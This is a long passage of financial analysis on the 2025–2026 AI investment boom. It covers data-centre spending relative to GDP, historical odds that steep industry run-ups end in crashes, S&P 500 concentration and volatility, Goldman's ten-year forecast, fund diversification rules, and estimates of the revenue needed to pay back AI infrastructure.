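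Measured spending is smaller. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that the US spent about 1% of GDP on data centres and factories for computing equipment in mid-2025, including 0.5% on data centres. In January 2026 they expected spending on data centres to reach between 0.8% and 1.3% of GDP in five years. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure alone should pass $800bn in 2026, about 2.5% of US GDP, but some of it goes on data centres in other countries and some is unrelated to AI.

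The same paper compares AI with six other investment booms and finds its size unremarkable, about equal to the US shale oil boom of the 2010s and half that of the 1990s technology boom. Van Nieuwerburgh instead finds that the telecom boom was small and that AI is the largest boom of all. Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things. Aldasoro and colleagues measure how much investment had risen by mid-2025, and their 1990s figure covers all spending on computers, software and communications equipment across the economy. Van Nieuwerburgh's 0.8% covers only telecom networks and fibre. Aldasoro and colleagues also report that total IT investment had reached 5% of GDP by mid-2025, above its peak in 2000.

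The research group Epoch AI measures the US AI build-out by adding spending on data-centre construction, its own estimate for networking equipment, and spending on computers above the earlier trend. Counting only computer spending above the trend keeps ordinary office computers out of the total, but it makes the result depend on where one draws the trend line. Much of the equipment is imported, so investment equal to 1% of GDP adds less than 1% to US GDP.

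In November 2026 the Federal Reserve said the pace of investment in this cycle may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom cycle. It was measuring companies' cash spending on capital investment, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值*. The Federal Reserve's comparison is more cautious than Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, which put AI far above telecom, but it describes money already spent.

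Torsten Slok of Apollo compared AI with housing in the summer of 2026. He wrote that housing investment had reached 6.6% of GDP at its height in 2005, more than twice the level of data-centre spending, but that data-centre spending was growing faster relative to GDP than housing had, according to Reuters' *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*. The difference in levels is less reassuring than it looks, because US residential investment usually runs at about 4.5% of GDP and the housing boom added only about two percentage points to that. Data centres were a tiny part of the economy a decade ago, so nearly all of their spending is new. The two booms may be about the same size when measured as a rise above normal levels. Housing was more dangerous because households and banks carried the debt.

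A boom's size relative to GDP is a poor guide to the damage afterwards. Growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average in the year after the booms that Aldasoro and colleagues studied. The largest slowdown followed the US technology boom, which was one of the smaller booms relative to GDP.

### How often steep rises end in crashes

Stories about famous bubbles leave out industries whose share prices soared without crashing. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) counts both those industries and the ones that crashed. The title refers to Eugene Fama, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on how markets price shares and doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance.

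They sorted US companies into 48 industries and searched the years from 1928 to 2012 for run-ups. To count, an industry's stocks had to gain at least 100% in two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points, which ruled out general rallies. The stocks also had to gain at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from an earlier slump. Forty cases met all three conditions.

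The study defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any high point within the next two years. Suppose an industry's shares reach 100 when the run-up qualifies, climb to 150 and then drop to 90. That counts as a crash because 90 is 40% below 150, even though somebody who bought at 100 has lost only 10%.

By this definition, 21 of the 40 industries crashed. The odds of a crash rise steeply with the size of the run-up, both in the US and in a separate test on other countries' markets from 1987 to 2012.

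| Two-year gain, both in total and above the market | US run-ups | US crashes | Run-ups in other countries | Crashes in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries at all times | | 14% | | 24% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

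Fama was right about average returns, though. Over the two years after a 100% run-up, the 40 industries matched the market on average, because the gains of those that kept rising offset the crashes. Industries that eventually crashed rose by another 30% on average before that, and took about six months to peak. Computer hardware completed a 100% run-up in March 1999, gained a further 113% over 17 months and then lost 68%. Software had run-ups in 1978, 1992 and 1999, and only the last ended in a crash.

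The sample is small and its cases overlap. Four of the 21 crashes belong to the technology bust of 2000 and another four to 1929. The 80% in the last row represents 12 crashes in 15 cases. Even if all 15 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. The international results show the same pattern with more cases, although the odds rise less steeply.

Greenwood and colleagues did not study AI, but Goldman's figures allow a rough comparison with their results. The AI companies in the S&P 500 gained about 208% over the three years to February 2026, while the whole index gained 76%. At a steady pace, the AI companies would have gained 112% over two years and the index 46%, a difference of 66 percentage points. That lead falls between the table's 50% and 75% rows, and between a fifth and a third of the US industries in those rows crashed.

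The comparison is more worrying for a smaller group, the AI companies other than the hyperscalers, many of which make chips and hardware. By Vanguard's count, their shares doubled in the first half of 2026 alone, while the S&P 500 rose by about a tenth. That probably puts them in the 100% row or higher, where more than half of industries crashed. The first estimate may also be too low because an AI basket combines slow and fast risers that the study would have put into separate industries. On the other hand, analysts pick companies for AI baskets partly because they have done well, which inflates the measured run-up.

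The autumn sell-off was not a crash for AI companies as a whole. Even if Bianco's 41 companies had borne the S&P 500's entire $8tn loss up to 20 November, they would have fallen by about 24%, well short of the 40% threshold for a crash.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that run-ups more often ended in a crash when volatility had risen, price gains had accelerated, newer companies had risen more than older ones, and many companies had issued new shares. In March 1999, 48% of software companies had listed or increased their share count by at least 5% within a year. In 2026 the hyperscalers mostly borrowed instead of selling shares, which is a better sign, but SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $156bn by listing. The study counts the proportion of companies that issue shares, whatever the amount, so two giant listings would barely affect that proportion.

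Sales growth did not help to predict which US run-ups would crash, and the industries that crashed often had real revenue. This matters for AI because the usual defence of AI share prices is that the revenue is real.

### What differs this time

The biggest difference from 2000 is that the companies behind most of the investment were very profitable before it began, and they have less debt relative to earnings than WorldCom had. Reuters reports that in the summer of 2026 John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave this as a reason for not worrying much about AI borrowing. Jeff Schmid of the Kansas City Fed was more worried and asked whether the industry was becoming "another too big to fail".

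Cash gives the hyperscalers less protection than it did. Their capital expenditure grew from $97bn in 2020 to more than $400bn in 2025, and cash from their other businesses covered it, but that cash falls short of the spending expected in 2026. In its remark about the telecom cycle, the Federal Reserve also said that strong cash flow had reduced the need to borrow at least until this year.

Data centres are also in use, and AI companies in 2026 rent computing power as fast as suppliers can provide it. Telecom companies in the 1990s, by contrast, laid fibre for traffic they expected years later, and after the crash only a small part of it carried any data. However, much of the capacity AI companies have ordered doesn't exist yet, and demand for existing data centres doesn't prove that the planned ones will fill. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed sees an advantage in this, because companies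 can still cancel an announced project but would be stuck with a finished one that nobody needed.

If demand falls short, the AI boom will leave less lasting infrastructure behind than earlier booms did. Brian Levitt, a strategist at Invesco, points out in Ren and Reinicke's article that investors can overbuild for a time without the technology failing, as they did with railways and the internet. Later owners bought the tracks and cables cheaply and used them for decades. But most of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which won't stay useful for nearly as long. The buildings and power connections would keep much of their use.

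Sebastian Raedler's European equity strategy team at Bank of America thinks China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 is a better precedent for the rally than the ones investors are using, according to Morningstar's *Bank of America strategists see a different historical parallel*. More than a billion Chinese workers then joined the world economy, wages took a smaller share of income and profits rose across many industries. The strategists cite analysts' forecasts of record profit margins of 12% worldwide, even excluding technology companies. If they are right, the gains from AI will go largely to the businesses that use it. That could justify high share prices across the market without justifying those of the companies that build data centres.

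Investors are also more suspicious than they were in 1999. More than 12,000 news stories mentioned an "AI bubble" in November 2025, about as many as in the previous ten months combined. Lichtenberg reports that 87% of the 23 market contacts surveyed by the Federal Reserve in autumn 2026 named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in spring. Widespread doubt may restrain borrowing and prices, but it has not reliably done so before. The economist Robert Shiller warned about high US share prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they fell.

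## Testing whether a concentrated index is riskier

The rise of AI companies has not made the S&P 500 noticeably more volatile so far, but it has raised what investors would lose in an AI crash. If AI companies make up 49% of the index and lose 40% of their value, the index falls by almost 20% even if no other share moves. In late 2022, when Goldman Sachs put AI companies at about 25% of the index, the same crash would have lowered the index by about 10%. The index's ordinary volatility depends heavily on whether AI shares and other shares tend to fall together, which changed a great deal between 2025 and 2026.

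### Counting companies by weight

The Herfindahl index measures concentration by squaring each company's weight and adding up the squares, which makes large companies count for much more than small ones. Dividing 1 by the result gives the effective number of companies, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. Two companies with 50% each have a Herfindahl index of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and an effective number of two. If one company has 90% and the other 10%, the Herfindahl index is 0.82 and the effective number is about 1.2.

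Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 was 8.04% on 18 August 2026, according to Equibles, and 0.0804 squared is 0.0065. The squared weights are 0.0047 for Apple and 0.0029 for Microsoft. The squared weights of all the companies add up to about 0.021, and these three account for two thirds of that. The effective number was therefore about 47, or 44 if Alphabet's two share classes count as one company.

*The Disappearance of Diversification* (Perlman, 2024) gives effective numbers of 125 for 2014, 83 for 2019 and 45 for 2024, the lowest since the data began in 1973. The index became much more concentrated between 2014 and 2024, and its concentration has hardly changed since. AI companies kept gaining after 2024, but more of the gains went to companies such as Micron and AMD, which were too small in 2024 to affect the calculation much.

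The Herfindahl index treats every company as separate. If Bianco's 41 AI companies always rose and fell together, they would behave like a single company with 49% of the S&P 500, and the effective number of companies would be about four. *Structural Concentration in Weighted Networks* (2026) tries to correct for this by giving more importance to companies whose returns move with many others. For 20 of the largest S&P 500 companies, the Herfindahl index was 0.088 and the corrected index was 0.194, because Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were both the largest companies and the most closely tied to the rest. The corrected index doesn't measure volatility, so it doesn't show how much an investor could lose.

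### How correlation affects volatility

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, which measures how far they usually are from their average. If an index returns 8% a year on average with a volatility of 16%, its yearly return is between −8% and 24% in about two years out of three. Variance is volatility squared. Correlation measures how closely two groups of shares move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfectly together).

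For an index made up of AI companies and other companies, the formula is:

Index variance = (AI weight × AI volatility)² + (other weight × other volatility)² + 2 × correlation × (AI weight × AI volatility) × (other weight × other volatility)

AI's contribution to the variance is the first term plus half of the last term. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies have a volatility of 28% and other companies 15%.

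1. AI companies' weight times their volatility is 0.49 × 28 = 13.7, which squares to 188.
2. For the other companies it is 0.51 × 15 = 7.65, which squares to 59.
3. If the correlation is zero, the last term disappears and the variance is 247. Its square root, 15.7%, is the index's volatility, and AI companies supply 188 of the 247, or 76%.
4. If the correlation is 0.7, the last term adds 147. The variance is 394, the volatility is 19.8%, and AI companies supply 66%.

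| AI weight | Correlation | Index volatility | AI's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.0% | None |
| 25% | 0 | 13.2% | 28% |
| 25% | 0.7 | 16.9% | 36% |
| 49% | −0.1 | 15.0% | 79% |
| 49% | 0 | 15.7% | 76% |
| 49% | 0.7 | 19.8% | 66% |

If AI and the rest of the index are uncorrelated, an index that is half AI is barely more volatile than one with no AI. An index with 25% in AI is less volatile than either, because gains in one group often offset losses in the other. With a correlation of 0.7, every increase in AI's weight makes the index more volatile. Of the three cases with 49% in AI, the least volatile is the one in which AI's share of the variance is highest, so AI could account for three quarters of the market's risk without the market being unusually risky.

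### Measured correlations

Bianco found that the six-month correlation between AI companies and the rest of the S&P 500 had turned slightly negative over the year to October 2026. In the illustrative example, that would put the index's volatility at about 15%. But a small negative correlation is hard to tell from zero, because six months have only about 126 trading days. Over that period, the measured daily correlation between two unrelated groups could easily be anywhere between −0.17 and 0.17.

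The correlation can also change quickly. Capital Group reports that the Magnificent Seven's correlation with the equal-weight S&P 500 was almost 1 in the second half of 2025 and had turned negative by the end of March 2026. The first figure is suspiciously high for daily returns. It may have been calculated from price levels, which look closely related whenever both groups rise over the same months. Even so, an investor who relied on the autumn 2025 correlation in spring 2026 would have misjudged how the two groups moved together.

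When investors sell AI shares to buy others, as many did in early 2026, the two groups should be negatively correlated. When they sell shares to hold cash, both groups fall. Bianco's figure predates the November sell-off, and correlations often rise in a panic, so the low figure is least reliable when investors would most need it.

The AI companies' stocks also move fairly closely together. Capital Group cites an S&P Global analysis that put the average two-year correlation among the Magnificent Seven at nearly 0.6 in 2024. The highest correlations were between Microsoft and two other hyperscalers, Alphabet and Amazon.

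### Whether concentrated markets have been riskier

*Exploring Investors' Concerns About Equity Market Concentration* (Alford, Azoulay and Schmidt, 2026), a paper from Goldman Sachs's asset management arm, compares the volatility of the S&P 500 with and without its ten largest companies. Over three decades, including them raised volatility by just under 1% on average, enough to take it from 15% to about 15.15%. In the few years to March 2026, when the index was most concentrated, including them slightly reduced volatility.

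The same comparison doesn't support the idea that more concentrated markets are more volatile. In developed countries outside the US, where the ten largest companies make up only 12% of the index, including them raised volatility by 3%. In emerging markets, where the ten largest make up 32%, including them lowered volatility by 1%. Each ratio is based on five years of monthly returns, so it reacts slowly to recent changes. Alford and colleagues also warn that a single event, such as a new regulation or a fall in technology valuations, could hurt all the largest companies at once.

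Kritzman and Turkington (2025) ran several tests in *The Fallacy of Concentration*. They divided the S&P 500 into five groups of equal total market capitalisation and measured each group's volatility from 1998 to May 2025, weighting the companies in each group equally.

| Average number of companies in the group | Volatility from daily returns | Volatility from monthly returns |
|---|---|---|
| 328 smallest | 21.9% | 19.1% |
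| 98 | 19.6% | 15.8% |
| 42 | 19.7% | 16.1% |
| 19 | 19.6% | 15.8% |
| 8 largest | 22.6% | 18.5% |

The paper emphasises that eight companies were about as risky as 328. It explains that large companies sell many products in many countries, so one large company is already diversified. The table also shows that the eight largest were about three percentage points more volatile than the three middle groups, but the paper gives this much less attention. Its explanation fits Amazon better than Nvidia, which depends heavily on one kind of customer.

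Kritzman and Turkington also tested a strategy of holding fewer shares and more cash whenever the US market became more concentrated, using data from 1926 onwards. The strategy earned 4.7% a year more than cash, with a volatility of 12.1%. Always keeping 68% in shares, which was the strategy's average, earned 5.6% more than cash, with a volatility of 10.7%. The returns are good evidence against selling because of concentration. The volatilities are weaker evidence, because changing the amount in shares raises volatility whatever the reason for the change. An investor who switched at random between 36% and 100% in shares would also average 68%, but would have about a tenth more volatility than one who never switched, which is most of the gap that Kritzman and Turkington found.

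Haghani and White (2026), in *Concentrating on Concentration*, repeated the test with three other measures of concentration. They found that selling when the market was concentrated made almost no difference to the return earned for the risk taken.

Using data for 1930 to 2024, Goldman's research department found instead that the more concentrated the market was, the higher volatility tended to be over the following year. The Great Depression probably explains part of this, because many small companies failed then, which raised concentration while share prices were volatile. In that case concentration was a symptom of the crisis, so the finding is weak evidence about a market that became concentrated because large companies did well.

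### Goldman's ten-year forecast

In October 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast that the S&P 500 would return 3% a year over the next ten years, compared with 13% a year in the previous decade. It saw a 72% chance that the index would do worse than US government bonds and a 33% chance that it would lag inflation, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Decade of Big S&P 500 Gains Is Over, Goldman Strategists Say* (2024).

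David Kostin, Goldman's chief US equity strategist, told Nathan and Grimberg (2024) in *Market Concentration* that the model uses valuations, profitability, interest rates, economic conditions and concentration. One of Goldman's measures of concentration divides the value of the largest company by the value of a company that is bigger than three quarters of the others. If it had left out concentration, the model would have forecast returns of 7% a year.

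| Yearly return | Source of the figure | Value of $100 after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Goldman's forecast | $134 |
| 7% | The model without concentration | $197 |
| 8% | Goldman's forecast for a typical share | $216 |
| 11% | Long-run average for the S&P 500 | $284 |

Concentration therefore accounts for four percentage points a year, or $63 on every $100 invested. Kostin attributed this large effect to the higher volatility that an index should have when it relies on a few companies, and to investors not getting paid for that risk. Shares in the leading technology companies cost 31 times yearly earnings, an earnings yield of about 3.2%, while ten-year government bonds paid 4.4%. Investors accepted the lower yield because they expected earnings to grow by about 20% a year. But over four decades, only about 3% of S&P 500 companies had increased their revenue by 20% or more for ten years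 in a row.

The forecast looked much too low in its first two years. The S&P 500 returned 17.8% in the first 11 months of 2025 (S&P Global, 2025) and 17.4% in the 12 months to 24 July 2026 (Charles Schwab, 2026). On 23 November 2026, even after the sell-off, it was at least 19% above its level at the end of 2024, whereas growth of 3% a year would have produced a gain of about 6%. The 19% estimate combines the 2025 return with the 8.9% gain to the end of May 2026, then subtracts 7% because the index's total value was still that far below its October peak.

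Two good years don't refute a ten-year forecast, especially as Kostin said that concentration is unrelated to returns over the following year. The forecast would still come true if the index returned about 1.5% a year from late November 2026 until October 2034. Kostin also said AI could make the forecast wrong, because the model had been too pessimistic during earlier periods of rapid technological change.

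### The case against the forecast

Owen Lamont of the asset manager Acadian, whom Nathan and Grimberg also interviewed, thinks that high valuations cause the poor returns that people blame on concentration. In 2000 the market was both expensive and concentrated, and it then did badly. Lamont argues that expensive shares tend to do badly whether or not they dominate the index. The break-up of the telephone company AT&T in 1984 shows why concentration on its own may not matter. Splitting one of the largest US companies into several immediately reduced concentration, but the telephone business was no safer than before.

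Kostin replied that differences in valuation explain less than 10% of the changes in concentration, so the model isn't counting the same thing twice. However, the period since 1930 contains fewer than ten separate decades, and a model with five inputs can fit so few outcomes well by chance. Kostin also said that concentration in 2024 was the highest since 1932 by Goldman's measure, but investors who bought in the summer of 1932 earned excellent returns.

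Critics of the forecast most often quote data from *Stock Market Concentration* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2024). The paper splits the years from 1950 to 2023 into periods when the ten largest companies were gaining share and periods when they were losing it.

| Period | Share of the ten largest companies | S&P 500 return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1963 | Rising | 16.4% |
| 1964 to 1993 | Falling | 10.5% |
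| 1994 to 1999 | Rising | 23.5% |
| 2000 to 2013 | Falling | 3.6% |
| 2014 to 2023 | Rising | 12.0% |

Carlson takes this as evidence that concentration goes with good markets, but it describes returns while concentration was rising, and Goldman's forecast is about returns after concentration is already high. The table partly supports that forecast, since returns after both peaks were below the 11.4% average. The shortfall was small after the 1963 peak and large after the 1999 peak, when Microsoft traded at 65 times its expected earnings and Cisco at 97 times. At the end of 2023, the three largest companies traded at between 21 and 31 times. The difference between the two peaks fits Lamont's view better than Kostin's.

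The largest companies have often lagged the index. From 1950 to 2023 the largest US company trailed the S&P 500 by an average of 1.9 percentage points a year, although the second and third largest beat it. Perlman finds that the ten largest companies lagged the index over every period studied after the peaks of 1973 and 2000. But two peaks are little evidence, and from 2014 to 2023 the largest company beat the index by almost 16 percentage points a year.

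Longer records show that the US market has been this concentrated before. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, who compiled market returns back to 1900, estimate that the ten largest companies made up 38% of the US market that year, according to Mauboussin and Callahan. The ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 in 2026 is close to that, though their share of the whole US market would be slightly lower because the S&P 500 leaves out thousands of small companies. Morningstar, using a different measure, finds that concentration in 2025 passed its 1930s peak. Lamont says three companies made up about 28% of the market in the mid-1950s, but this can hardly be right if, as Mauboussin and Callahan report, the ten largest never passed 30% between 1950 and 2023.

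Many countries have more concentrated stock markets than the US. In a study of 47 countries that Mauboussin and Callahan cite, the ten largest companies made up 48% of the market on average between 1989 and 2011. At one point Nokia alone was about two thirds of the Finnish market. Nokia later lost most of its value, so the fact that high concentration is common doesn't make it harmless. A Finnish investor could spread the risk by buying foreign shares, but investors worldwide would find it harder to diversify away from US shares, which make up about 60% of the world's stock market.

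Concentration can arise by chance, without a bubble. Haghani and White describe a model by Bye, Kvaerner and Werker that starts with identical companies and gives each one random yearly returns with a volatility of 27.5%. After 50 years, about 1% of the companies make up a third of the market, which is close to what has happened in the US. This happens because a 20% rise adds ten times as many dollars to a company that has grown tenfold as to one still at its starting size.

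Most of these authors have a commercial interest in the answer. Perlman works for MFS, which sells actively managed funds, and Turkington works for State Street, which runs one of the largest S&P 500 index funds. Academic economists are divided too. In a February 2024 survey that Mauboussin and Callahan cite, 30% agreed that investors should consider alternatives to capitalisation-weighted indices, 45% disagreed and 25% were unsure.

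### What it costs to hold less AI

Investors who want less exposure to AI without choosing individual shares can buy an equal-weight fund, a fund that caps the weight of the largest companies, or a fund that excludes AI companies.

| Method | AI's share if the S&P 500 has 49% | Estimated cost for each $100 invested |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 8% | About $22 over 2024 and 2025 |
| Limit of 3% per company | About 38% | About 60 cents from limiting Nvidia and Microsoft, over two years to May 2026 |
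| Leaving out AI companies | None | $44 over three years to February 2026 |

The S&P 500 returned about 25% in 2024 and 18% in 2025, including dividends, while its equal-weight version returned about 13% and 11%. Over the two years, $100 grew to about $147 in the ordinary index and $125 in the equal-weight one. In 2026 up to late February, the equal-weight version returned more than four times as much as the ordinary index, according to *Market dispersion widens as mega-caps stumble, equal-weight index takes lead* (Scheid, 2026). A ratio like this can be large even when the difference is small. If one index gains 1% and the other 4%, the difference is only $3 on $100. The lead may not have lasted, since AI companies supplied most of the S&P 500's gain to the end of May.

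Kostin says equal weighting beat the ordinary index in nearly 80% of ten-year periods since 1970. *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets* (2026) shows that how it compares with the ordinary index depends on changes in concentration and on how widely companies' returns differ. When large companies' share of the index falls, an equal-weight fund does better than the ordinary index because it holds less of them. When returns differ widely, resetting to equal weights each quarter can also help, because the fund sells shares that have risen and buys shares that have fallen.

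An equal-weight fund is less concentrated but takes on other risks. It puts as much money into the 50 smallest companies in the S&P 500 as into the 50 largest, and Kritzman and Turkington found that the smallest had a volatility of 28.8%, against 19.2% for the largest. Haghani and White write that equal weighting is also a bet against other investors, because not everyone can do it. The smallest companies each make up about 0.01% of the index. If investors who owned a tenth of the whole index all switched to equal weighting, they would need to hold 0.02% of the index's value in each company, twice what the smallest ones are worth.

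A cap limits the weight of the largest companies and spreads the excess over the rest. With the August weights and a limit of 3% per company, six companies would be at the limit: Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Broadcom. The effective number of companies would rise from 44 to about 97. The cap would reduce the index's dependence on Nvidia much more than its dependence on AI. AI's share would fall only from 49% to about 38%, because much of the money would go to smaller AI companies such as Meta and Micron.

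The cost of capping each company's share of an index depends on which large companies do well. Over the two years to late May 2026, Nvidia beat a large S&P 500 fund by 61 percentage points, while Microsoft lagged it by 42. If each company had started at 6% of the index, cutting Nvidia to 3% would have cost an investor about $1.80 per $100 invested, and cutting Microsoft to 3% would have saved about $1.30.

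Leaving out AI companies altogether has reduced returns the most, judging by Goldman's version of the S&P 500 without them. The bank launched that index only at the end of the three years, when it was clear which AI companies had done well, so its past returns may exaggerate the reduction. The November sell-off reversed some of it. If AI companies bore the whole loss up to 20 November, the full index fell by about 11% while an index without them didn't fall at all.

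Investors who left AI out may not have gotten lower volatility in return. In the illustrative example, removing all AI companies lowers the index's volatility only from 15.7% to 15% if the correlation is zero, but from 19.8% to 15% if it is 0.7.

### Issuer limits in bond funds

Many bond funds limit how much they hold of any one borrower's debt, and index providers publish versions of their indices that cap each borrower's share, often at 2% or 3%. These limits make more sense for bond funds than for stock funds. A bond can lose all its value but can never pay more than the promised interest and repayment, so a fund gives up little return by holding less of a successful borrower's debt.

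These limits have hardly affected AI borrowers so far. In J.P. Morgan's $8.6tn index, a 2% limit would allow $172bn of bonds from one company. The dollar bonds Amazon sold in 2026 up to late November came to 0.7% of the index. Each of the five hyperscalers could reach 2%, for a total of 10%, without exceeding the limit. A fund that wanted less AI debt would need a limit for the whole group, and would first have to decide which borrowers to include.

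A fund can also set a lower maximum holding for the bonds of weaker borrowers. Oracle's ten-year bonds lost about 6% after its large bond sale in September 2025. A fund with 0.5% of its money in those bonds instead of 1% would have lost 0.03% less of its total value, or $30,000 less on a $100m fund.

### When an index outgrows the fund rules

Laws in the US and Europe limit how concentrated a fund can be. Under the US Investment Company Act of 1940, a fund can call itself diversified only if, within at least 75% of its assets, no single company makes up more than 5% of the fund. Fund managers usually take this to mean that positions above 5% can add up to no more than 25% of the fund.

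By this test, the S&P 500 was slightly too concentrated in August 2026. Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet's two share classes together and Microsoft each made up more than 5%, and their combined weight was 25.8%. Index funds didn't have to sell anything, because a fund keeps its status if rising prices alone take it over the limit, but it can't then buy more of the large positions. An index fund has to buy every stock in its index whenever savers put in new money, so in 2019 SEC staff agreed that it could go over the limit to follow its index, without a shareholder vote, if it told investors that this might happen.

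US tax law has a looser limit with a harsher penalty. At the end of each quarter, positions that each exceed 5% of a fund can together make up no more than half of it, and no single company can make up more than a quarter. A fund that breaks the rule may have to pay corporate tax on its profits. Rising prices alone don't count as a breach of this rule either. The S&P 500 is well within the limit, but funds that hold only technology or fast-growing companies can come close to it.

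Index providers often act before that happens. In July 2023 Nasdaq made an unscheduled change to the Nasdaq-100 to reduce the combined weight of its largest companies. Limits in sector indices can distort the weights. In early 2024 the rules of a widely followed S&P technology index kept Nvidia at about 6%, while Apple and Microsoft each had more than 20%, although the three companies were fairly close in value. Funds that tracked the index missed much of Nvidia's rise. When Nvidia overtook Apple that June, the rules reversed the two companies' positions, and the funds had to buy Nvidia at a much higher price and sell most of their Apple shares.

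European rules normally limit a fund to 10% in any one company, but let index funds hold up to 20%, or 35% for a single company in exceptional conditions. An S&P 500 index fund could therefore still match Nvidia's weight in the index if that weight doubled, while an actively managed fund would have to stop at 10%.

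## Judging whether AI revenue can support the spending

By the most widely quoted calculation, AI companies' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was probably less than half of what it would take to pay off the data centres bought since ChatGPT came out. But revenue at the two largest AI laboratories was growing by almost 50% a quarter. Whether the gap closes depends mainly on how long that growth continues and how long the chips last.

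### Cahn's payback calculation

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia has updated his estimate of the revenue needed to pay for AI data centres every year since 2023. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) takes the roughly $750bn that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026 and doubles it to $1.5tn. He assumes that the cloud company and the company selling the AI product together keep half of what customers pay as margin, leaving the other half to pay for the data centre.

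Calculating from Nvidia's sales gives the same answer. Chips are about half the cost of a data centre, so Cahn doubles Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue to estimate total spending, then doubles it again for the margin. In 2023 Nvidia was selling about $50bn of these chips a year, so the revenue needed was $200bn. The 2026 figure implies sales of about $375bn a year. Cahn expects this method to start giving too low a figure, because it leaves out the chips that Google and others design for themselves and because memory has become much more expensive.

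The $1.5tn is the revenue needed over the whole life of the equipment bought in one year. Figures like this are easy to misquote. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* treats Cahn's earlier $600bn as revenue needed every year, and 中财网's *AI需赚3万亿美元回本 科技巨头现金流压力大* (2026) describes the $1.5tn as spending on AI infrastructure.

But the yearly reading becomes correct if the spending continues. Suppose hyperscalers spend $750bn every year on equipment that lasts five years. Each year's purchases need $300bn of revenue a year. By the fifth year, five sets of equipment are in use, and together they need $1.5tn a year. If the equipment lasts three years, each set needs $500bn a year, and the three sets in use also need $1.5tn a year.

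### Changing the assumptions

The margin has to cover everything except the data centre, including electricity, salaries, interest and profit, and each company in the supply chain adds to it. If a laboratory spends 70 cents of each customer dollar on computing, and the cloud company spends 70% of what it receives on data centres, 49 cents of the customer's dollar pays for the data centre, which is close to Cahn's figure of half. For any margin, the revenue needed is the data centre spending divided by one minus the margin.

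| Margin | Total revenue needed for $750bn of spending | Per year over three years | Per year over five years | Per year over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1,250bn | $417bn | $250bn | $208bn |
| 50% | $1,500bn | $500bn | $300bn | $250bn |
| 60% | $1,875bn | $625bn | $375bn | $313bn |

Cahn doesn't count interest as a separate cost, so it has to come out of the margin. If hyperscalers borrowed the whole $750bn at 5% and repaid it in equal instalments over five years, they would pay $116bn in interest, or 15% of the margin. Laboratories pay higher rates. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with 9% annual interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. At 9%, the interest on $750bn repaid on the same schedule would be $214bn.

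The $750bn could be too high because Amazon's $220bn budget for 2026 includes robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). It could also be too low because a total for hyperscalers leaves out the data centres that developers and specialised cloud firms pay for.

Cahn estimates that all the spending since ChatGPT's launch requires about $3tn in revenue, or $600bn a year if the equipment lasts five years. Comparing that with current revenue is a harsh test, because some of the equipment bought in 2026 isn't running yet and so hasn't earned anything.

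### Other payback estimates

In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), the Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings use a more detailed model and reach a gloomier conclusion. They estimate that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX have spent about $1.2tn on AI since 2024 and earned $277bn from it. The six companies would need $2.4tn of AI revenue over the next six years to break even, and $3.8tn to earn the same return as on their existing businesses. In the next year alone they would need $520bn to $850bn, which is three to four and a half times their estimated AI revenue this year (this implies about $180bn for this year).

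Bernstein and Cummings say AI revenue needs to triple only in the next year. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports that it must triple or quadruple every year for a decade. That can't be right, because tripling $180bn ten times gives more than $10 quadrillion, many times the size of the world economy.

Bernstein and Cummings also add the $5.7tn that analysts expect the six companies to spend from 2026 to 2030, and find that the companies would need $13.1tn to $18.7tn of revenue over ten years. Doubling the same spending, as Cahn does, would give $11.4tn. Bernstein and Cummings get a higher figure at least partly because they include the companies' cost of capital.

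The consulting firm Bain has the highest estimate of the revenue the industry would need, $6tn a year by 2031, according to *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026). That is four times the yearly spending. If spending held steady at $1.5tn, Cahn's method would give only twice that amount, or $3tn.

Goldman Sachs also found in September 2026 that hyperscalers' AI revenue was below break-even, but Peck describes the bank as more optimistic about the eventual return. Cummings told Peck that AI will probably make trillions of dollars in profit, but not soon enough to justify the investment. The disagreement is mostly about timing. Bernstein and Cummings point out that electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%. Investors in AI can't wait that long, because the chips will wear out or become obsolete first.

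### What AI companies earn

The cloud results below come from *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026) and *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期* (罗, 2026). Anthropic's results come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and OpenAI's come from *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026).

| Business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth | Operating profit or loss |
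|---|---|---|---|
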